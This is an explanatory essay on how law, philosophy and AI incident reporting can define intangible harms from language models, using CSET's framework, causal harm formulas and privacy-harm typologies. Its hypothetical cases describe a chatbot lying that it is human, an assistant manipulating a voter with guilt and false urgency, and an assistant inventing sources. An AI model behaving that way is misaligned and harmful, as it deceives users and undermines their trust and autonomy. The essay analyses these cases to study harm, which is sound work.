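# Intangible harms from deployed language models: how to define them and how law and incident reporting can recognize them

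## What an intangible harm is and who has to recognize it

An intangible harm is one that has no material or physical effect, or that nobody can directly observe. Common examples are distress, loss of trust and damage to a reputation. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, produce text, which affects people mainly by changing what they believe and feel. Much of the harm these models could do is therefore intangible. People disagree about when such effects count as harm, which matters to courts and to the organizations that collect reports of AI failures.

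In the companion case, a free chatbot tells an adult for months that it is human. When she learns the truth, she is upset but not ill. She has no bodily injury and no medical diagnosis, and she has lost no money because the service was free.

In the persuasion case, an assistant uses guilt and false urgency to sway an undecided voter. He too has no injury, financial loss or diagnosis, and he stays content with his choice, so he has no complaint.

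In the invented-sources case, ten million people use an assistant that invents some of its sources. Nobody is hurt or ill, nobody can identify a sum of money they lost, and most users never notice anything wrong.

### Two ideas in one definition

One widely reused definition comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) set out CSET's AI Harm Framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* after a year of annotating about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI systems that caused harm or raised concern. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of incidents in the same archive, bases 10 of its 13 harm categories on CSET's taxonomy.

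Hoffmann and Frase call a harm tangible when it is material and therefore "observable, verifiable, and definitive". A third party can watch it happen, verify it afterwards and judge with certainty whether it occurred. Examples are a broken arm, a damaged car and a loss of income. CSET's summary page describes intangible harm as harm that "cannot be directly observed or does not have any material or physical ...". The event that causes it and its consequences may be visible, but the harm itself usually is not. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. A bystander could see the video and the child's tears, but the harm could still occur if the child never cried or if nobody else was in the room. It is also much harder to verify afterwards than a broken arm.

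The "or" in that definition joins two separate ideas, that the harm is hidden and that it is immaterial, and Hoffmann and Frase do not always combine them in the same way. Their glossary describes intangible harm as typically not observable and does not mention material effects. Their later summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes it as "neither material nor observable in itself", which in effect replaces "or" with "and". The version with "or" is the broadest because a harm has to meet only one of the conditions, while the version with "and" excludes any harm that is immaterial but observable.

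Some intangible harms can be observed. One of the framework's examples is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that Google's AdSense delivered ads for criminal-record checks at significantly higher rates on searches for Black-identifying names than for white-identifying ones. A researcher can count the ads, so the unequal treatment is observable even though it need not cost anyone money. Hoffmann and Frase remark that bias, misinformation and rights violations are relatively easy to assess with sufficient certainty, although they class all three as intangible. There are also tangible harms that nobody can observe in an individual case. When CSET applies its framework to the AI Incident Database, it counts a reduction in lifespan as tangible. Losing years of life is physical, but if a patient takes a slightly wrong dose for a decade, nobody can observe the years that patient lost.

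With a hidden harm, everyone may agree that it would count, but it is hard to find out whether it happened. With an immaterial harm, people can know all the facts and still disagree about whether they add up to a harm. A full transcript would show what the assistant wrote to the undecided voter, but not whether a man who is happy with his choice has suffered a setback. The invented sources mostly pose a problem of evidence, because a librarian can establish in minutes that a cited article does not exist, while what ten million readers came to believe because of it remains hidden. The companion case poses both problems. Other people have to take the woman's word for how upset she is, and they may believe her entirely and still doubt that being upset is enough to count as a harm.

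Under the framework, an AI harm has four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behavior. A harm event is harm that definitely occurred. A harm issue is harm that did not occur but had a reasonable probability of occurring, and a near miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent. The AI does not have to be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened without the AI's behavior. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check, so Hoffmann and Frase do not count the crash as an AI harm. The link is easy to establish in the companion case, where the lie came from the chatbot itself, but much harder for the voter, who might have made the same choice without the AI.

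### Reporting and liability

Incident reporting collects events so that other people can learn from them and act. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviewed such systems in nine safety-critical US industries. Of these systems, commentators most often hold up the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. According to its NASA bulletin, *CALLBACK*, the system grew out of the TWA 514 air disaster and began work in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, agreed to fund it, and NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs it. Reports are voluntary and confidential, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. A NASA presentation (2021) lists "weak signals" among the things the system looks for and states that it is not a system of accountability or enforcement.

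Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes one of his safety reports in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call drowned out part of an air traffic controller's message, and he thought he was cleared to enter a zone of controlled airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing came of it, but he filed a report because the same misunderstanding could happen again in more dangerous circumstances. Most events collected through safety reporting involve no injury. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm.

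The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) explains that in a liability suit, the victim rather than the state sues whoever she believes injured her, and if she wins, the court normally orders that party to compensate her. All the money a plaintiff receives in an ordinary lawsuit therefore comes from a defendant, whereas New Zealand's accident compensation scheme pays victims from a common pool.

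A reader without legal training needs five terms:

- A tort, in the definition of New Jersey Courts, is an act or failure to act that injures or harms someone and gives that person grounds to sue for damages.
- Damages are the money that a losing defendant pays the plaintiff (the person who sued), either to make up for a loss or to punish and deter, as the glossary entry in Public.Law's *Damages* has it.
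- Standing is the plaintiff's connection to, and harm from, the matter of the lawsuit, and U.S. Courts list the lack of it among the objections a defendant can raise before trial.
- Product liability, the subject of the open textbook chapter *Products Liability*, covers the remedies available when a defective product causes personal injury or other damage.
- Consumer protection law sets rules for how businesses treat their customers, which public authorities, and often the customers themselves, can enforce.

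Rules like these can exclude a case before anyone asks whether there was a harm. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) points out that India's Consumer Protection Act defines harm broadly but does not cover free services, and so may leave out incidents with free AI applications. This exclusion could apply to the companion chatbot, which is free.

### Why the thresholds can differ

A mistaken finding of harm has more serious consequences in court than in a reporting scheme. Suppose the woman in the companion case had known all along that she was talking to a machine. If a reporting scheme had recorded her as deceived, an analyst would have lost an afternoon's work and someone would have to correct the database. If a court had made the same mistake, the company would have to pay for a deception that never took place, and other companies might redesign their products to avoid a similar judgment.

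The threshold for acting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *M* the loss from overlooking a real harm and *F* the loss from acting on an unreal one. Acting makes sense when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If overlooking a harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a scheme should record anything with more than a one-in-ten chance of being real. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises to one half, which is roughly what US courts require in most civil suits. A similar argument applies to deciding which kinds of effect count as harms. A database can list a contested category, mark it as contested and drop it later, but a court has to decide who pays.

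*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports the premise that reports are cheap. It judges that reporting may cost government and companies less than other proposals for regulating AI, since a company incurs costs only when an adverse event occurs and regulators can ask for more documentation as severity rises. The report adds that reporting can reveal harms no regulator had specified in advance, which is another reason for a low threshold.

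Even if each report takes little effort, a large number of them can burden a reporting system. Wei and Heim warn that setting the threshold too low floods a scheme with reports of doubtful use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes an unresolved debate over wider mandatory reporting. Wider reporting increases the burden on companies and authorities, especially where people must review each report by hand. Its supporters argue that only wide reporting reveals harms that look insignificant in isolation but become severe in aggregate. If the invented sources are a harm, they are one of this kind.

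Reporting and liability are not always separate. Some reporting schemes exist to hold companies accountable, and these can work. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study in which mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average. But they also find that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. A mistaken report does little harm only while it stays out of court, and people who expect a fine do not volunteer information. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, the procedure by which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents.

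Accascina wants AI companies to have similar protection, so they can share failures without each report leading to a lawsuit or an enforcement action. One reader, Justin Philip Flores, objected in a comment that pilots file reports because they get limited immunity for doing so, and that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies the same after a run of containment failures. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without anyone's report, while the public learns of an AI failure when the company chooses to disclose it. His second point is especially important in the companion and persuasion cases, where the best evidence is a private conversation on a company's servers.

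### Two opposite errors

Any definition of intangible harm can go wrong by missing real injuries or by treating every annoyance as a harm.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, shows how injuries can go unrecorded. It classified 409 incidents as psychological harm. The most frequent type was addiction or compulsive use, with 79 incidents, while anxiety or distress, also on its list of types, had none. It is hard to believe that no child in these cases was distressed. The study cautions that its counts reflect what surfaces in public reporting, and that dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional dysregulation are underreported because they build up in private and rarely produce a distinct event. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, which leaves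 detection to the people affected. The contented voter will never file a report, and neither will most users of the assistant that invents its sources, so a definition that depends on complaints would miss both cases.

Narrow wording causes a similar problem. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves took the encryption key along with the data. In the states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

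A definition of intangible harm can also be too broad. In October 2020, a Scottish soccer club broadcast a match with an AI-powered camera that was supposed to follow the ball but kept following a referee's bald head. Hoffmann and Frase report that some people would call this an inconvenience, while others could argue that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress and therefore harm. If any degree of distress counts as harm, the definition includes the referee and everyone a chatbot has ever irritated. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about tangible ones.

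Tort law can reject such claims without measuring how bad anyone feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tennis player who loses and has no claim for his bruised ego, because his opponent had no legal duty to let him win. The companion case is harder to reject on this ground, because a company may well have a duty to tell its users whether they are talking to a machine.

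## Whether a person can be harmed without losing anything

A company can break a duty to a user without leaving her worse off. For months the woman in the companion case enjoys talking to what she believes is a human, pays nothing and has no complaint. Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot has harmed her at that stage. They differ over which parts of a person's life count and what to compare her situation with. *What is Harming?* distinguishes the substantive component of a theory of harm, which is the choice of what counts, from the formal component.

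### Setbacks, comparisons and wrongs

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg starts from the orthodox legal view that to harm a person is to invade one of her interests. She has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Welfare interests are interests in what nearly everyone needs, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests rest on a person's own long-range aims, such as raising a family or writing a book. Merely wanting something does not create an interest. A football fan who has placed no bet may long for a victory without having a stake in it. An ulterior interest requires a stable, deep-rooted want whose fulfillment the person can reasonably hope for and can influence by her own efforts.

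Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, adds a second condition. He distinguishes harm as a setback to an interest from harm as a wrong, which violates someone's rights, and in criminal law he counts only cases that are both. A boxer who loses a tooth in a fight he agreed to suffers a setback but no wrong. Feinberg also recognizes "non-harmful wrongs", which violate a right without setting back any interest, but he considers them rare. His definition is narrow because he wanted to know what the state may make a crime. As Edwards points out in *Harm Principles*, he also treats preventing serious offense as a separate good reason to prohibit conduct, even if the conduct does no harm in his sense.

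The counterfactual comparative account defines harm without reference to rights. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for someone if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur than she is as a result of it. The closest possible world is the one that differs from the actual world only as much as the event's absence requires.

*Harm and Its Moral Significance* (Shiffrin, 2012) rejects the idea that harm consists in becoming worse off. Shiffrin argues that standard models treat harms and benefits symmetrically, although preventing a harm seems morally more important than providing a benefit of similar size. She also argues that these models misidentify harms. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life leaves the patient better off than he would have been, but Shiffrin still counts the loss of the leg as a harm because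 it calls for justification and gives others a reason to relieve the suffering. She links the importance of harm to autonomy rights, but only briefly suggests what a better account would look like.

A third group of philosophers thinks that some wrongs matter even when they don't affect anyone's welfare. Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, argues that the state should protect each person's sovereignty over her own affairs, and that a principle concerned only with harm misses a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want to prohibit. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) notes that critics of the harm principle use harmless trespass as an example. A stranger might let himself into an empty house, rest for an hour and leave everything as he found it. The owner has lost nothing, but the stranger had no right to decide who may use the house.

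Applying this to a lie requires a further argument, because a trespasser uses the owner's property, while a liar need not use anything that belongs to the listener. The companion case is closer to trespass than most lies are, because the company gets months of the woman's time and confidences on terms she never agreed to.

### The companion case in numbers

Suppose a monthly score out of 100 measures how well the woman's life is going. In this invented example, she would score 60 with no chatbot and 65 with a chatbot that disclosed that it was a machine. She scores 70 while she believes the lie and 50 after she discovers it.

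| Compared with | While she believes the lie (70) | After discovery (50) | Six months of belief, then three of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot (60) | 10 better | 10 worse | 30 better |
| An honest chatbot (65) | 5 better | 15 worse | 15 worse |

While she believes the lie, she is better off than she would be under either alternative, so on the comparative account the chatbot has not harmed her. Once she finds out, she is worse off than under either. An assessor using this account would therefore find no harm in the fifth month but harm in the seventh.

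When an assessor adds up the whole period, whether she was harmed depends on the baseline. Six months at 70 and three at 50 make 570 points, against 540 with no chatbot and 585 with an honest one. The company can say that its product left her 30 points better off than no chatbot, and she can answer that the lie left her 15 points worse off than an honest one. If the deception lasts *m* months and the distress lasts *n* months, her total falls below the no-chatbot baseline only when *n* is greater than *m*, but below the honest-chatbot baseline whenever *n* is greater than *m*/3. After six months of deception, distress that lasts between two and six months therefore leaves her worse off than an honest chatbot would have, but better off than no chatbot.

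The comparative account helps somewhat in choosing a baseline. If the event is the lie, the baseline is what would have happened without it. She might have kept talking to an honest chatbot and scored 65, or she might have closed the app on learning that it was a machine and scored 60. Nobody observed which she would have done. If she is complaining that the company released the product at all, the baseline is what would have happened with no chatbot.

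Another approach is to ask how she would have fared if the company had done its duty. Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* attributes to the philosopher Joseph Raz the view that judgments about harm depend on prior judgments about people's rights and duties. If the company owed her honesty, the right baseline is how she would have fared with an honest chatbot. The drawback is that nobody can then cite the harm to explain why the company owed her honesty.

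If she discovered the lie because a friend told her the truth, then on the comparative account the friend harmed her by 20 points a month, since she would have stayed at 70 had the friend said nothing. The chatbot's lie contributed to the same drop, but the account does not single out the chatbot as the one to blame. Feinberg's second condition does, because the friend violated none of her rights.

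In all these results, the score measures how her life feels to her. Someone who thinks it is bad for a person to live under a deception, even one she doesn't know about, would dispute the figure of 70. If the deception takes more than 5 points off that score, she is already worse off than with an honest chatbot. If it takes off more than 10, she is worse off than with no chatbot. The comparative account therefore implies no harm before discovery only when combined with a particular view of what makes a life go well.

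### Harm in causal models

AI researchers have expressed the comparative account mathematically so that software can consider harm when it chooses an action. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The survival rate is 80 percent under both, so it doesn't distinguish between them. But half of the patients whom the second treatment kills, or 10 percent of everyone who receives it, would have survived untreated. The first treatment causes no such deaths.

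To capture this difference, Richens and colleagues define the harm that an action caused, given what followed. For a set of separate possible outcomes, and in slightly simplified notation, their formula is:

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*d*, *x*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

- *h* is the amount of harm.
- *a* is the action that the system took, which in the companion case is claiming to be human.
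- *d* is the default action, which serves as the baseline. Here it is admitting to being a machine.
- *x* is the context, meaning facts about the user and her situation that the action does not affect.
- *y* is the outcome that actually followed, and *y′* is an outcome that the default action might have produced instead.
- P(*y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) is the probability that the default action would have led to *y′*, given what the system did, the context and what followed.
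- *U* is the user's utility function, which assigns a number to how good each combination of action, context and outcome is by her own preferences.
- max{0, …} counts the difference in utility only when the default would have been better for her, and counts zero otherwise.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for every possible *y′*.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the woman would have kept using an honest chatbot and a 20 percent chance that she would have left. After discovery, the harm is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10, or 14 points. Before discovery, both differences are negative, so the harm is zero. The formula keeps harm separate from benefit, so a designer can give harm extra weight. This answers part of Shiffrin's complaint that standard models treat the two as symmetrical.

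*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse for her than the default level and if taking that action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. "Strict" harm also requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse.

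The default level works much like an entitlement. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they consider it an advantage that their definition shows where people disagree. With the figures above, however, even a high default would not make the lie harmful before it was discovered, because no alternative would have given the woman more than 70.

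Their definition deals with a defense that a company might well raise, that a rival's chatbot would have told her the same lie. If so, she would have ended up at 50 anyway, and a simple comparison shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. They hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so the heart attack harmed him. Similarly, if we hold fixed that the rival never lied to the woman, the first company's lie counts as the cause of her distress.

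The two groups disagree about default actions. Beckers and colleagues object that the formula gives zero harm when a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction, because following the guidelines is the obvious default. The same problem could arise if every companion app claimed to be human and an assessor took industry practice as the default. The formula would then give zero harm for that claim, whichever app made it. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition attributes harm to some harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple models.

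Both definitions need a causal model and a utility function, each of which is hard to supply for beliefs and autonomy. The causal model must include what the woman would have believed and done if the chatbot had been honest. Nobody can observe both versions of events, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot determine the harm, although an upper limit on it can be calculated. A drug trial at least produces a count of deaths, but there is no equally clear count of what people came to believe.

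The utility function is even harder to specify. If it records only how people feel, an undiscovered deception scores zero. If it also gives some weight to holding true beliefs or making up one's own mind, somebody has to choose the weight. In the persuasion case, the assistant may have changed the preferences that the function is supposed to describe, leaving the voter content by the standard of his new ones. Beckers and colleagues allow the use of someone else's utility function. They suggest that a parent's might be the right one for judging whether going without ice cream harms a child, but few adult voters would accept having harm to them judged that way.

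### The person who never finds out

Suppose the woman never learns the truth and dies content. Feinberg's essay provides the materials for an argument that the lie harmed her anyway:

1. To harm a person is to invade one of her interests.
2. Whether something fulfills or defeats an interest depends on what is actually the case, and not on what the person believes or feels.
3. The woman has an interest in knowing whether she is confiding in a human.
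4. The lie defeats that interest whether or not she finds out.
5. The lie therefore harms her even if she never finds out.

Feinberg adopts the first premise to see where it leads, without claiming that it is self-evident. He adds that only human beings, alone or in groups and organizations, can invade an interest, so on his account the company, not the software, would have harmed her. A defender of the comparative account would object that invading her interest does not harm her unless it also leaves her worse off on balance. *What it means for an event to harm* distinguishes harming someone in some respect from harming her overall. With that distinction, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that the lie harms her in one respect, which months of enjoyable conversation may outweigh.

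In support of the second premise, Feinberg borrows a distinction from the philosopher W. D. Ross. A want is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about, and satisfied when the person feels content because she believes it has. A false belief can therefore produce satisfaction without fulfillment. Feinberg argues that fulfillment is what matters, because people are pleased at getting what they want only if they wanted the thing itself and not just the pleasure. In his example, hundreds of strangers in a remote part of the country despise a man because of a libel he never hears about. Feinberg says the man's interest in his good name has suffered, even though his feelings and finances have not.

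Classical utilitarians disagree because they think only experiences count. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* explains that they do not regard a person as harmed if he never learns that a desire of his went unfulfilled. They could say that the libel example seems persuasive only because libel is a wrong, and that people mistake their disapproval of the wrong for evidence of a harm.

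Another of Feinberg's examples is harder to explain away like this. A man spends thirty years building an institution, which collapses a month before his death. His friends hide the news and he dies contented. Even if nobody wronged him by causing the collapse, it is still natural to say that things went badly for him. The example supports the second premise, but it does not show that deception is itself a harm. The collapse harmed the man, and his friends deceived him out of kindness. An argument about the chatbot has to identify something that the lie itself defeated.

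This is why the third premise is the weakest of the four. By Feinberg's test, a passing wish to know what one is talking to is not an interest. The woman's case is fairly strong if she told the chatbot things she would tell only a person, or arranged her evenings around what she took to be a friendship. Feinberg includes the desire for other people's affection and esteem among the wants that can ground an interest, and a friendship with a chatbot she believed was human might well involve that desire. The evidence would have to come from how she lived during those months, since her reaction afterwards could be only surprise or embarrassment.

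Her later distress does not establish the harm either. Feinberg writes that people are "commonly enough disappointed, dissatisfied, even frustrated without suffering harm". Shiffrin reports that Judith Jarvis Thomson held a similar view, that distress that depends on a belief, such as anger or disappointment, does not by itself give anyone a claim against others. On the comparative account the harm begins when the woman finds out, but on Feinberg's it occurs while she is still content, and her later distress may add nothing to it if it falls short of illness.

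One objection to the fourth premise is that there is no agreed baseline. If the woman's interest is in having a human companion, the objection succeeds, at least in part. An honest chatbot would not have given her a human companion either, so the lie set back that interest only if it stopped her from looking for one. If her interest is in knowing what she is confiding in, the choice of baseline makes no difference. An honest chatbot would have told her what it was, and with no chatbot she would have had nothing to be wrong about. Her overall well-being differs between the two baselines, but she is not deceived in either.

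The argument therefore holds for some users but not others. A man who asks a chatbot once, out of idle curiosity, whether it is human has no stake in the answer, so on Feinberg's account a false reply does not harm him, though it may still wrong him. Shiffrin does not think legal liability requires proof of harm, and courts have long awarded token sums, called nominal damages, for certain wrongs that cause the victim no loss.

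## What the theory of privacy harm offers

Long before language models were deployed, privacy lawyers had to decide whether a wrong without a visible loss can be a harm. When a company misuses personal data, its customers often have no financial loss or physical injury to show. *Privacy Harms* (2022), by the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, describes a New York case about a bank that sold its customers' data in breach of its own privacy policy. The court found no actual harm, because the customers "were merely offered products and services which they were free to decline". Each customer's injury in such cases tends to be small, and it may depend on what somebody does with the data years later.

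US courts prefer physical and financial losses, so plaintiffs look for such losses to include in their complaints. In a suit over apps that collected data from iPhones without consent, the court accepted that the users were harmed because the transmissions drained their batteries and took up storage. Citron and Solove object that battery life was not why the users sued. The woman in the companion case could likewise claim for the electricity she used while chatting, but that is not why she is upset.

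In 1890, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued in *The Right to Privacy* that invasions of privacy injure people's feelings. Four privacy torts grew out of their article, covering conduct such as spying on someone or publishing their secrets. These torts allow a plaintiff to recover for emotional distress alone, while courts are more skeptical of other claims based only on distress.

### Being watched, and having information used against you

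In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2010), the legal scholar Ryan Calo sorts nearly all privacy harms into two categories. Subjective harm is the unwanted perception of being observed, such as the anxiety or embarrassment of someone who believes others are watching her. Objective harm is the forced or unanticipated use of information about a person against that person, as in identity theft. Calo compares subjective harm to assault, which in tort law is the apprehension of unwanted physical contact, and objective harm to battery, which is the contact itself.

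Neither category of harm requires a human observer. Shoppers buying embarrassing products feel more uncomfortable when a dummy camera points at the register. Calo also imagines police software that scans a psychologist's notes and fines every patient who mentions smoking marijuana, without any officer reading them. The same reasoning applies to chatbot conversations that no employee reads.

Calo wants his categories to supply two tests. The first, a limiting principle, rules out a privacy harm where the label would be wrong, because the wrong label can hide the value at stake. When the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraception, it relied on marital privacy, although Calo thinks the real issue was arguably liberty. The second, a rule of recognition, identifies a privacy harm that no court has yet named. For example, marketers compile lists of elderly and disabled people who find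 it hard to look critically at a sales offer. Advertising to the elderly becomes a privacy problem when marketers use sensitive information to single them out.

An 1881 case that Calo discusses, *De May v. Roberts*, resembles the companion case. A woman gave birth in front of her doctor and a man she took for his medical assistant. She later learned that the man was an untrained acquaintance of the doctor, and the court allowed her to recover damages even though she had not objected to him at the time. The woman in the companion case also let something into an intimate part of her life because of a false belief about what it was. If she minds that a company holds a record of her confidences, she has suffered a subjective privacy harm, but if she minds only that her friend never existed, her distress does not come from being observed.

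Whether the persuasion case involves a privacy harm depends on what the assistant knew about the voter. If he had mentioned his late father's politics and the assistant used this to make him feel guilty, that could be an objective harm, although Calo also requires the use to be adverse, and the voter is content with his choice. If the assistant would have put the same pressure on anyone, there is no privacy harm. Calo says the same of an advertiser who uses a beautiful spokesperson to sell cars to everybody. The invented-sources case falls outside both categories because it involves no information about the users.

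Calo also finds no harm, subjective or objective, when thieves steal someone's records but never use them and the person never learns of the theft. He separates harms from violations and accepts that either can occur without the other. By the same reasoning, the companion chatbot causes the woman no subjective harm until she learns the truth. The comparative account implies the same if only her feelings count.

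### Seven types of harm

Citron and Solove describe harms more broadly, as injuries, setbacks, losses or impairments to well-being. They sort privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. The first two are tangible. Psychological harm divides into emotional distress and disturbance. Autonomy harm restricts or unduly influences people's choices and has six subtypes, four of which appear in the table. The language-model examples are hypothetical.

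| Harm | Example from privacy law | Counterpart with a language model | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational | A credit report wrongly labels someone a potential terrorist | A chatbot falsely states that a real person committed a crime | Good |
| Emotional distress | Someone's secrets appear online and she feels humiliated | The woman in the companion case learns the truth | Partial: nobody exposed her secrets |
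| Disturbance | Telemarketers keep calling | A companion app keeps messaging a user to draw her back | Good |
| Coercion | A clinic refuses treatment unless the patient hands over data for marketing | An app locks a user out of old conversations until she agrees to let the company train on them | Good |
| Manipulation | A campaign uses personal data to influence voters | An assistant uses guilt and false urgency on a voter | Partial: it may know nothing about him |
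| Failure to inform | An employer never shows an applicant her background check | A chatbot conceals that it is a machine | Partial: the missing fact is not about her data |
| Thwarted expectations | A company shares data that it promised to keep private | An assistant that its maker advertises as reliable invents sources | Partial: the promise is not about data |
| Discrimination | An employer uses data from a health app to deny promotions | A model gives worse career advice to users with certain names | Good |
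| Relationship | A member of an online fertility group reveals another's confidences | A user stops trusting people she meets online | Partial: the chatbot may have kept every secret |

The two remaining autonomy harms are lack of control over one's data and chilling effects, which occur when people avoid lawful activities such as speaking freely. Both apply easily to AI companies' records of conversations. European courts have had to decide whether loss of control is damage in itself.

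Citron and Solove describe failure to inform in two ways, and the companion case fits one better than the other. Their opening list describes it as not giving people enough information to make decisions, which covers the case. Their full entry limits it to decisions about personal data and privacy rights. The woman made such decisions whenever she chose what to confide, and she might have confided less had she known the truth. But the narrower description leaves out her decision to spend her evenings with the chatbot.

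The category of thwarted expectations would help her more, because it treats undermining her choice as a harm in itself. Courts usually dismiss such claims unless the plaintiff can also show an economic, emotional or reputational loss. Citron and Solove reply that contract law already protects preferences with no market value. When a builder departs from the agreed plan, the owner can sometimes recover the cost of doing the work properly, even if that work would add little to the property's value. One court awarded $90,000 where the unfinished work had reduced the property's value by $3,000.

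Citron and Solove quote Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921) that builders have no general license to install whatever they consider "just as good". A company makes a similar argument to the builder's when it says its chatbot was as good a companion as any human. The case is weaker support than the quotation suggests, because the builder had fitted a different brand of pipe of the same quality, and Cardozo did not make him pay to replace it. An argument from contract also requires a promise, and a company may deny that anything its chatbot wrote was part of the contract.

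Manipulation is the closest match for the persuasion case, but Citron and Solove concede that the line between manipulation and acceptable persuasion is contestable. They found few privacy suits about manipulation. Shaun Spencer, whom they cite, doubts plaintiffs could show that a manipulative message caused their harm, since people respond so differently to the same message.

Citron and Solove assume in their typology that a party collects, uses or discloses information about people. The typology therefore does not fit the main problem in the three recurring cases, which is what the system puts into the conversation. If each company deleted every conversation as soon as it ended and never used it for anything else, most privacy complaints would disappear. But the woman could still say that the chatbot lied to her, the voter could still have made his choice under false pressure, and the invented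 sources would still be false.

### Whether these are privacy harms at all

María Angel and Calo, in *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (2024), criticize the whole field for this kind of stretching. They trace it to Solove's earlier work, which gave up on defining privacy and instead classified the problems that courts, officials and scholars discuss under that name. They argue that this approach makes privacy cover whatever those groups call privacy. Scholars have used it to bring in consumer manipulation and algorithmic bias. Yet a fake CNN headline on TikTok about climate change would still seem out of place at a privacy conference, and Angel and Calo say nobody can explain why.

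They think this causes practical problems. A mislabeled harm may go to the wrong agency. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, may be the better body for privacy violations, while the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division knows more about discrimination. A broad label also hides conflicts between values. Testing a system for bias can require more data about the people it affects, which may reduce their privacy. Chatbots raise the same conflict, since an investigator checking whether a companion app deceives its users may have to read their most private conversations.

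The best reply to the essay comes from a 2007 article by Solove, which Calo quotes. Solove considered the objection that one of his categories, the spreading of false information about people, was not really about privacy. He answered that it was "nevertheless a problem", however it was classified. Woodrow Hartzog, another privacy scholar, argued in 2021 that setting aside the question of what privacy is had freed scholars and lawmakers to work on larger issues.

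Solove's reply works well for an incident database, which can record that a chatbot deceived someone without deciding whether the deception invaded her privacy. It works less well in court. Plaintiffs can sue for distress alone under the privacy torts but not under most other claims, so a plaintiff who can call a chatbot's lie an invasion of privacy has less to prove. A court would need a reason to give her that advantage and deny it to someone just as upset by an ordinary lie. Solove's reply does not supply one, whereas Calo's limiting principle at least gives the court something to look for. The typology is still useful as a list of interests that a language model can set back, including peace of mind and the ability to make one's own choices, whether or not they count as privacy interests.

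### What people report

Citron and Solove built their typology largely from legal cases, which over-represent injuries that somebody thought worth suing over. Chapman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Legal Lens*, compared their typology with what people say has happened to them. In January 2025 they recruited 164 paid participants in the United States through the research platform Prolific. Participants read definitions of the 16 types of privacy problem in Solove's earlier classification, said which they had experienced online, and described up to three of them. After excluding hypothetical examples, the researchers had 369 reports from 151 people. Two researchers classified each report independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. A report could fall into several categories.

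Tangible harm was rare, with two reports describing economic harm and one describing physical harm. Autonomy harms appeared in 37 percent of reports, psychological harms in 17 percent, reputational harms in 11 percent and relationship harms in 3 percent. The most common category, at 50 percent, was loss of psychological safety, which the researchers had added to the typology. It included fear of a future loss, such as identity theft after a data breach, and lasting suspicion of technology.

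The new category overlaps with Citron and Solove's category of emotional distress, which already includes fear and anxiety. It also includes the time people spent changing passwords, which is not a feeling. Still, the high figure suggests that worry about what might happen next is a large part of how people experience these incidents. Courts are often reluctant to treat that kind of worry as harm.

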